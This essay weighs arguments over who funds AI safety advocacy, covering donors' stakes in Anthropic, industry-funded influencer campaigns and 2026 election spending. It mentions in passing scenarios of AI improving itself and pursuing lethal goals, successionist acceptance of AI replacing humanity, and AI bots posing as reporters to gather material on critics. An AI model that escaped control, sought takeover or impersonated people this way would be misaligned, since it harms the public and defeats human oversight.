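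There is a real conflict of interest. Anyone who might get a job inspecting AI companies has a reason to think they need inspecting, and an inspector whose donors own shares in one company may treat it gently. The foundation has much weaker evidence about particular groups. It criticises METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, because its chief executive has supported open borders and because METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither fact shows that METR's tests are wrong or that it favours Anthropic. Critics could compare METR's findings with those of evaluators who have different funders, or check whether METR judges Anthropic more leniently than its competitors.

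SB 1047 is a useful test of the capture theory because the groups Weiss-Blatt criticises supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be strange if it had been designed to protect the largest companies. Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. These positions are therefore more consistent with one company hoping to gain from the bill than with the whole industry hoping to. They are also consistent with the simpler explanation that supporters thought the bill would make AI safer.

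### Size, secrecy and truth

Critics often claim that the network is large, that it hides itself, and that the fear it spreads is unfounded, as if one of these claims proved the others, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

Grant records and lists of organisations mostly show that the network is large, although the published totals vary widely. Proving coordination requires more evidence, because two groups can receive money from the same donor and still disagree. That evidence would be joint plans, shared instructions or grants that depended on taking a particular position.

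To show secrecy, critics need evidence that someone withheld information from people who had a reason to want it. *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt's fullest attempt, published in Techdirt, draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman. Gleiberman found that the movement spoke to the public about global poverty while its committed members concentrated on AI and other existential risks. Old forum posts support her finding. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, wrote that year that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, said the arrangement felt, "with some exaggeration", rather like a conspiracy or a church.

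These posts are good evidence that some prominent members managed the movement's image, and newcomers who came to fight malaria had reason to feel misled. They are weaker evidence for Weiss-Blatt's claim that the founders planned this from the first day. William MacAskill wrote openly in 2012 that new members tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and that the arguments about existential risk often convince them. That could describe a recruitment tactic, but it could also describe people changing their minds. In 2019 a movement guide advised members to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked.

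The posts also describe people who played down their fear of AI, whereas the campaigns since 2023 have spread that fear as widely as possible. Someone could have done both at different times. But an old habit of keeping quiet about AI does not show that viewers of a video in 2026 don't know who paid for it. To show that, critics have to look at the video and its disclosures. Weiss-Blatt's totals rely largely on data that effective altruist organisations published, so at least some funders were not hiding their grants from people who looked for them.

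Whether the fear is unfounded depends on what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and whether people can control them. Weiss-Blatt sometimes argues on these grounds. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she objects to a documentary that set Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She thinks the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. But comparing credentials is a weaker argument against warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, who is also a pioneering computer scientist.

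*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) more usefully examines the reasoning behind *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both depend on the claims that AI will rapidly improve itself, become far more intelligent than people, and then pursue goals that are lethal to them. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails, regardless of who paid for it. The evidence on each claim keeps changing, so a critique from November 2025 needs checking against what models have done since.

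Critics can also consider the fear unfounded without blaming donors. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the fear partly to decades of films about science out of control, such as *Godzilla* and *Dr. Strangelove*. Another cause it suggests is that events such as the 2008 financial crisis weakened faith in democratic societies' ability to manage themselves.

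### Ten voices with one source

Showing who paid for a claim does not show that the claim is false. Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right, but funding still matters to people who can't judge the arguments themselves and so rely on experts' opinions.

Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an expert who studies the question independently will issue a warning 60% of the time if the risk is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. Each independent warning should then multiply the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If ten experts issue warnings, the effect depends on how many of them reached their view separately:

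| Separate judgements behind the ten warnings | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the risk is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 | 86% |
| 4 | 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 | 36% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the strongest part of the critics' case. If nine of the ten experts are repeating the tenth, a listener who counts them separately will put the probability at 86% when it should be 14%. The last row covers a donor who pays only people certain to issue a warning whether or not the risk is real. Those warnings carry no information, so the listener should return to 10%. Nothing in the calculation takes the probability below 10%, so discovering the donor can justify disregarding the warnings but not treating them as evidence that AI is safe.

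Two researchers with the same donor may have reached their conclusions independently and then applied to Coefficient because it is the largest funder in their field. In that case the donor has only made their views easier to hear. What researchers said before they received any money is therefore a better guide to their independence than a list of grants. Yudkowsky, for example, turned to the alignment problem around 2003, long before Moskovitz and Tuna had a foundation. But many younger researchers first came across the subject in a course or student group that the donors paid for, so their agreement should count for less.

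The discount applies only to testimony, meaning claims that people accept because of who makes them. If a funded laboratory publishes a repeatable experiment, others can check the result without trusting the laboratory. Readers still have reason to ask which experiments it chose not to run or publish, because a donor can influence which questions it studies even when every published answer is correct.

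## The case that the money serves AI companies and crowds out other harms

Other critics of the funding want more restraint on AI companies, whereas Sacks and his allies want less. Some say that donors' preoccupation with extinction has drawn money, researchers and lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Others say that the donors and the people they fund are too close to AI companies, especially Anthropic, to oppose them.

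### Gebru and the research agenda

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on racial and gender bias in facial recognition, co-led Google's AI ethics team until late 2020. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published a month after FTX collapsed, Gebru (2022) argued that the scandal had distracted people from effective altruism's influence on science. In her view, the movement was driving the AI research agenda and had created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She described billionaires paying for projects to prevent an AI apocalypse, while 80,000 Hours ranked technical safety research and the governance of future AI as the two best careers.

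Her point about a race has held up fairly well. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI early on, then fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial. He later helped get Anthropic started. Both companies are now among the leaders of the race. But Google and others had strong commercial reasons to build the same technology, so showing that donors helped two of the competitors is easier than showing that they started the race.

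Safety research can also help companies directly. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that several kinds of safety research have failed to solve alignment but have improved AI models' performance. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. A model that follows instructions is usually both safer and easier to sell, so a donor who pays for such research may also be improving a product. This is a real drawback of the donors' preference for technical work, but it applies less to grants for public campaigns.

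Davis is less convincing when he cites Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion as a sign that AI safety is no longer neglected. That figure is what investors think the company is worth, and most of its spending goes on building and running models.

### Does fear of extinction displace other fears?

Many people have made some version of the distraction argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected examples from the press, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, and reconstructed the reasoning:

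1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, but so did academics and civil society groups who did not share their commercial interests.

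These are reasonable objections, although Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for FLI, which campaigns on existential risk. A lack of evidence that fear of extinction attracts investment doesn't show that it has no effect on investment. The reconstruction also leaves out philanthropy, so it doesn't address Gebru's complaint about who pays for research.

In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society, or emphasised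 its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, which holds that people can only worry about so much. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Someone answering a survey can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software without worrying less about either, but a grantmaker who spends a million dollars on one can't spend it on the other. Congressional staffers face a similar choice because they have little time for AI.

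*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes a milder criticism. It sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, but thinks that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken efforts to govern it. It wants policymakers to concentrate on accountability, and does not claim that people can care about only one kind of risk. Many AI safety campaigners could accept much of this, since rules that hold companies responsible for the harm they cause apply to both discrimination and disasters.

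### Budgets, careers and lawmakers' time

By Davis's count, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants (58%) to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) to global health and development. Coefficient's own figures suggest that about a third went to AI.

AI didn't necessarily take the money from global health, since Coefficient sharply increased both budgets in 2026. Malaria also isn't the cause Gebru wants funded. If Moskovitz and Tuna had never heard of AI risk, they would more likely have spent the money on pandemics or farm animals than on audits of facial recognition. To show that AI safety took money from work on discrimination, critics would need to find a donor who switched from funding that work to funding AI safety.

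The crowding-out argument is stronger for researchers than for funding. A young computer scientist who could study either bias or alignment has a reason to choose alignment, which offers generous fellowships and free courses and has a careers charity urging people to join. Donors can therefore draw researchers away from work on bias without reducing its funding. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers moved for this reason, and some would not have worked on AI's social effects anyway.

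Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness, social inclusion and accountability in AI, told *The Washington Post*, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that the money flowing to opposing camps had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it, and this weakens the response to AI when its effects on civil rights need more attention. She therefore blames the industry's political spending as well as the safety donors.

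The Pentagon's attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 fit Hickok's description. However, Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, could point to a shared declaration of AI policy priorities whose supporters included Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. One of its priorities, accountability for AI companies, is close to what Hickok's own organisation wants. So the campaigns have sometimes united politicians as well as dividing them. It is harder to say whether civil rights lost out, because an administration opposed to most AI regulation might have rejected civil rights rules even if nobody had funded AI safety.

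### Who owns part of Anthropic

The donors clearly have financial ties to Anthropic. Dario Amodei approached Jaan Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors, and Tallinn's investment has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire"). *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, adds that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is a non-voting observer on its board. The newsletter reports some of Coefficient's totals carelessly, but Tallinn's investment is well documented.

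Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic and served as a board observer. By the day of the company's stock market listing, the *New York Times* expected his stake to be worth billions. He told the paper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. He has also written on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, is moving too fast for society to control.

The founders own far more, with each holding about 240 million shares, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offering price of $83, each holding was worth about $19.9 billion. Their value can fall quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading and had fallen towards $1 trillion little more than a week later.

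Many of the owners of these shares come from the same circles as the donors. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) traces Amodei's involvement with the movement to 2008. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about whether to give $10,000 to a tuberculosis charity or a vaccination charity. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both say they are not effective altruists. Shultz doesn't believe them, noting that Daniela Amodei and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, wrote on their 2017 wedding website that they were "both excited about effective altruism".

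Anthropic encourages new employees to commit part of their shares to charity. Shultz also quotes a writer who had spoken to dozens of staff and found that when they talked about the IPO, the most common topic was where to donate. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks this should worry people. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and says it will send billions of dollars to the movement.

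Staff have also moved from Open Philanthropy, the main funder, to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who started Open Philanthropy's AI programme, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith announced a similar move that November in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019, investigating beliefs that guided its choice of causes, and left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. A grantmaker whose former colleagues work at Anthropic may find it awkward to fund a campaign against the company, and may also be more likely to believe that it means well, though neither move shows that Anthropic influenced a grant.

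Donors' ties to AI companies are most awkward when the donors also fund groups that rate those companies. Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores twelve AI companies on their safety practices and has consistently ranked Anthropic first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also reports that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including its rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. SaferAI has, however, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence against favoritism. The scores may well be fair, but anyone citing Anthropic's first place should also disclose who funded the ranking.

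### "Too cozy" with the industry

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who share the donors' fears. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its approach to safety and co-wrote *AI 2027*, told *The Washington Post* that safety advocates do not raise the alarm in order to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them much. This is more plausible than a deliberate effort to help the companies, because people tend to go easy on companies where their friends work and where they might want a job, even without being told to.

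In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and is too open to handing the future to AI. He concludes that humanists should take the lead instead. The second complaint is about what some effective altruists value, so it would still apply if they sold all their shares in AI companies. Some people in and around the movement think artificial minds could matter morally, and a few, whom critics call successionists, would accept a future in which AI replaced humanity. Someone with that view might object only to an AI takeover that went badly.

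The ties between Coefficient and Anthropic support Williams's point about closeness, but the charge about AI succession fits the public campaigns poorly. FLI named its advertising campaign "Protect What's Human" and held a contest around an essay called *Keep the Future Human*. FLI denies that it belongs to effective altruism, so Williams could count it among the humanists. If so, humanists already run one of the largest public campaigns, funded by a donor who supports the same cause as the effective altruists.

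In 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Williams's article. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, CAIS received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. Moskovitz's money therefore helped to fund the organisation behind a magazine that now attacks the movement he supports. CAIS has also taken a side in the argument, saying that effective altruism should have less influence on AI safety and organising a public statement against Anthropic the day before Williams's article appeared.

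Companies can also gain influence through the rules campaigners ask for. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Tim Scott, 2026) examines *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026 in which AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Two AI policy nonprofits helped organise the letter. Scott warns that the result could make a small circle of companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. This resembles Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture, but Scott objects to the power of the whole industry, including the companies that campaign for fewer restrictions.

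METR, which tests advanced AI models, depends on AI companies regardless of who its donors are. It has sought funders outside the usual network, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. But it can test unreleased models only because OpenAI and Anthropic allow it to, and it could lose that access after a harsh report. A law giving inspectors the right to access these models would do more for METR's independence than another donor could.

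### Grantees against the donors' company

Some grantees' actions are the best reply to the charge of closeness to AI companies. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Supporters of the distraction argument had for years said similar things about AI companies in general. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS calls the signatories a "rare coalition". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put their number at more than 1,000.

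Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists CAIS's more specific charges. CAIS says Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, by dropping promises to pause even if competitors kept going. It also says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.

The signatories include Max Tegmark of FLI, Nate Soares of MIRI and Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias. The most telling name is Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, the research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient in 2026. He signed a public attack on a company in which Coefficient, his employer's main funder, had invested. His signature shows that a very large grant did not keep him silent, though it can't show that every grantee feels equally free to speak.

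Other people in AI safety have criticised Anthropic's politics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company's leaked draft federal AI bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI.

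Grantees have also supported laws that companies oppose, as CAIS's lobbying arm did with California's SB 1047. But Anthropic cautiously supported that bill and donates to Public First Action, which favours AI regulation, so this support is better evidence that grantees are independent of the industry as a whole than that they are independent of Anthropic. MIRI and PauseAI are harder for critics to explain, since they want to halt the work that Anthropic's value depends on. Critics can fairly reply that such groups get very little of the money.

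Owning shares does not explain that pattern on its own. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, yet his Survival and Flourishing Fund favours speed limits on AI and was the only large grantmaker to support the Center for AI Policy. In December 2026 he told the BBC that AI training should pause, saying "That process needs to stop" (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). Coefficient, whose main donor also invested early in Anthropic, has spent most of its AI money on research. Its staff's friendships with people at Anthropic may partly explain this, as may their research training, but two donors are too few to tell these explanations apart.

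Donors can also answer the charge by giving up the profit. Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, and the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This largely removes the suspicion that they support AI safety to enrich themselves. But it passes the financial interest on to charity. If the founders gave 80% of their shares, the total would be

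7 × 240 million × 0.8 ≈ 1.34 billion shares

so every dollar on Anthropic's share price would add about $1.34 billion to what they have to give. That is more than Coefficient gave to all causes in some recent years. A nonprofit that hopes for some of this money has a reason to avoid campaigns that could bring the price down, even if no donor ever mentions it. The founders could weaken that incentive by selling the pledged shares as soon as the rules allow and putting the proceeds into investments unconnected with AI.

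## The case for the funding, and the comparison with industry campaigns

Defenders of the funding think that if advanced AI might kill everyone, somebody should pay to warn people. They consider it much less important that the funders are rich or belong to a particular movement. Many add that AI companies and their investors also pay for persuasion, often more secretly, and that critics who object only to effective altruists' money are applying a double standard.

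### Why donors should pay for warnings

One argument for the funding is that many of the people who warn about AI would lose money if governments slowed it down, and people are usually more believable when they speak against their own interest. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for ways to pace the technology's development in July 2026, and that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea in September. The argument is weaker for executives, because a warning that their product could escape human control also suggests to investors that it is powerful. A researcher who gives up a job to issue the same warning benefits much less from making the technology seem powerful.

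A donor doesn't need to be sure that the warnings are right. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 5%, and that all the public campaigning so far has cut that chance by one-thousandth of itself, to 4.995%. With 8 billion people alive, the campaigns have saved, on average,

0.05 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 400,000 lives.

Plausible shares of Weiss-Blatt's total imply that the campaigning cost between $277 million and $832 million, which would be roughly $700 to $2,100 for each life saved. The best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save one. This is the strongest form of the defence, and it doesn't rely on people who have yet to be born. But nobody can measure the one-thousandth. Someone who thinks the campaigns polarise the subject, or discredit it with failed predictions, could reasonably make that number negative, and the same arithmetic would then give 400,000 lives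 lost.

Warnings also bring in little money. A company can recover the cost of advertising a chatbot from sales, but nobody can sell a lower risk of extinction, because people who don't pay benefit as much as those who do. Economists call such benefits public goods and expect markets to supply too little of them. Governments often fund public goods, but a group trying to change a government's policy can hardly count on that government for money. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strict federal rules and had almost nothing to sell, closed when its grants ran short.

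The argument works less well for online video. YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators, so a video as popular as Drew Spartz's can earn back some of its costs. Alarming stories have also sold newspapers for centuries. Donors may therefore be paying for some frightening videos that somebody would have made anyway. This is less of a concern for briefings to congressional staffers about AI, which earn no advertising revenue.

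Defenders also point out that social movements have always had patrons. Arthur Tappan, a New York silk merchant, was the first president of the American Anti-Slavery Society and one of its main funders. The publisher Miriam Leslie left most of her fortune to the campaign for women's votes. Few people would now say that Tappan's money made opposition to slavery fake. But rich Americans paid for the campaign for Prohibition and for eugenics research too, so a list of patrons can't show that a cause deserves support. Matthew Adelstein made a more careful argument in his 2025 reply to Sacks. He said that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it, though by the same reasoning their belief doesn't show that the risk is real.

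Finally, defenders of the funding argue that people are owed information about the danger, whatever they then decide to do about it. AI researchers have discussed the probability of human extinction among themselves for years, while most voters and lawmakers heard little about it. ControlAI, the British group that sponsors YouTube videos, calls this an "awareness gap". Defenders say campaigns are needed because people can't ask for protection from a danger they have never heard of.

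The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 gives this some support. Johnston puts the views of Coxon's posts at 173 million. But views are a poor measure of what people want to know, since people also click on things that merely frighten them.

The awareness gap also justifies some campaigns much better than others. A course or a long interview can tell people what researchers fear and why. FLI's television adverts leave out extinction, so they need a different defence, such as the ordinary right to campaign for a law.

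### Paid messengers for the industry

The argument from equal treatment requires evidence that the industry does what critics accuse safety donors of doing, and there is a good deal of such evidence.

Build American AI is an advocacy nonprofit attached to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single federal law in place of state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's campaign-finance tracker, names the network's main backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors.

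In spring 2026 a marketing agency offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. The agency also invited Taylor Lorenz, a journalist, who wrote about it in *WIRED*. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reproduces parts of her article. Its publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, campaigns against large technology companies, but the passages quote the campaign's own documents. In a sample script, the speaker worried that China would get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

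The campaign started with left-leaning women who post about family and daily life, and then looked for left-leaning political commentators and men. One mother told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. She and another creator labelled their posts as adverts but didn't name the advertiser.

FLI's "Protect What's Human" campaign used much the same method when it paid teachers, parents and veterans through People First. Both campaigns paid to use the trust that people place in someone who seems like a neighbour. FLI announced its campaign under its own name, which counts in its favour, but a viewer who sees a single video won't have read the announcement.

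A larger operation became public in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that a marketing firm called Urban Legend probably paid more than 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to promote articles about AI. Most of the articles served the interests of at least part of the industry. Some attacked "AI doomers", and others defended the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Most of the posts gave no sign of payment.

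The evidence is in the links, which sent readers briefly through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, that recorded the influencer and the campaign before the article opened. Many of the web addresses readers reached listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Code from the firm's web app, archived in 2023, contains terms under which the firm pays creators for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also invited followers to join as paid influencers.

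The influencers very likely took part in a scheme that paid them, but it is much harder to tell who hired the firm. One post was labelled as an advert and mentioned Build American AI. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, but Nvidia could have benefited without paying for them. The campaigns also did not serve a single industry interest. A common theme was that OpenAI and Anthropic were too "woke", a message OpenAI's president presumably did not welcome, and three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Urban Legend, most of whose campaigns have nothing to do with AI, declined to comment.

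Some of the promoted articles were by Jordan Schachtel, who had accused Humans First of being an astroturf group built by effective altruists. Model Republic uses these articles to connect the campaigns with Innovation Council Action, a political group that Schachtel advises. This connection doesn't show that he knew about the payments, and it doesn't affect his case against Humans First, which depends on who incorporated that group and who lent it money.

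OpenAI's part in a child-safety coalition is better documented, because the people it misled complained. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, agreed to combine their rival California ballot measures on chatbots and children. Other advocacy groups objected that the combined measure would shield AI companies from liability. The two organisations put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature, and the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition began supporting that effort. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition and was its only funder as of April.

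In March the coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse its list of priorities. Some told *The San Francisco Standard* that they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out. The newspaper described the priorities as vague and fairly uncontroversial, so the groups that left were objecting mainly to having unknowingly lent their names to a company. This is the closest of these cases to astroturfing, because a company that the law would regulate was collecting signatures from organisations that parents trust.

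Other accusations against the industry's side are less settled. The Tech Oversight Project cites research by the Midas Project, another campaign group, linking Leading the Future to a fake news site that used AI bots posing as reporters to gather damaging material on the industry's critics. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. The complaint alleges that two of the network's super PACs paid suppliers through shell companies to hide what they were buying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

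### A study of 10,000 hostile posts

The Midas Project also publishes Model Republic, so the investigations of paid influencers come from a party to the dispute. Creators from the Frame Fellowship were due to work with organisations such as the Midas Project. The Midas Project's funding sources matter to readers of its studies, just as Coefficient's grants matter to readers of Transformer.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, tried to find out whether the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation on 8 September came from honest sceptics or from a campaign connected to the industry and the White House. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety with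 the "woke left", criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

Every line of attack began before September and rose sharply after Coxon's posts. Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the *All-In* podcast. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who regard talk of catastrophe as hype from AI companies. He concludes that the accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

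The study shows that people with a financial or political interest in light regulation were among the loudest critics, but it can't show that they coordinated. A keyword search finds posts that use the same words, so the results will look alike even if the people who wrote them have never been in contact. The simultaneous rise is also weak evidence of coordination, because a thread with 173 million views would give thousands of people a reason to post in the same week.

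Looking for the most active accounts adds another bias. Suppose 10,000 people criticise AI safety advocates in a month. A hundred of them work for the industry or its political groups and post 50 times each, because commentary is part of their job. The other 9,900 post once each. The industry's people are only 1% of the critics, but they write 5,000 of the 14,900 posts, about a third, and fill a list of the hundred most active accounts. This could happen even if none of them had received instructions.

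Johnston could have tested for this by running the same kind of search on supporters of AI safety. They also posted far more after Coxon resigned, and many of the most active probably work for organisations with the same few donors. If that isn't proof of a conspiracy among effective altruists, the same pattern among their opponents isn't proof either. Weiss-Blatt's maps of the AI safety movement have the same limitation.

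Better evidence of coordination would be payments, shared drafts, or identical wording that appears before any public event could explain it. The tracking links in the November investigation are evidence of this kind, so it is much the stronger of the two. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) offers evidence of intermediate strength. It reports that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. Similar phrasing on an obscure bill is harder to explain by chance than a shared dislike of "doomers", though influencers do copy one another.

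### Election spending in 2026

Elections are the only part of this contest in which both sides must report much of their spending. The early totals seemed to weaken the defenders' case. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November, three days after the midterms. Of this, $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules.

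The industry figure was too low. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already reported $28.4 million for Leading the Future and its affiliates by 16 October, and the network kept spending until election day. Citation Needed has since raised the count to $37.6 million. The $44.4 million figure covers groups with very different donors.

The largest of them is the Public First network, which wants binding safety rules for the most advanced AI and has an arm for each party. By 1 December the Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, and the Republican arm $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Together that is about $26.4 million of the $44.4 million total, which leaves roughly $18 million for everyone else on that side.

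| Side | Main known sources of money | Spent for or against federal candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | $37.6 million |
| Public First network | Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit that Anthropic supports; AI researchers | $26.4 million |
| Other groups that favour stronger rules | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors, a cryptocurrency founder | about $18 million |

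Leading the Future therefore outspent its main rival by about $11 million, but the groups that favour regulation together outspent it by about $7 million. Each side can truthfully say that the other spent more, depending on whether teachers' unions count as allies of the AI safety movement. The three rows total $82 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a figure close to this, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

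Other counts differ because they measure different things. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports $48 million for the safety side by mid-October, including donations by individuals. Meta's state-level political spending is a separate matter. *The AI influence network's power players* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two others. If even a modest part of that money belongs in the comparison, the industry side spent more.

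Transformer's tracker also depends on its staff, who choose which committees to follow and then take the data automatically from federal filings, according to *About This Tracker*. In Citation Needed's *Public First*, White, who doubts that Public First really acts in the public interest, counted $23.3 million for the network in October. That is consistent with Transformer's later total.

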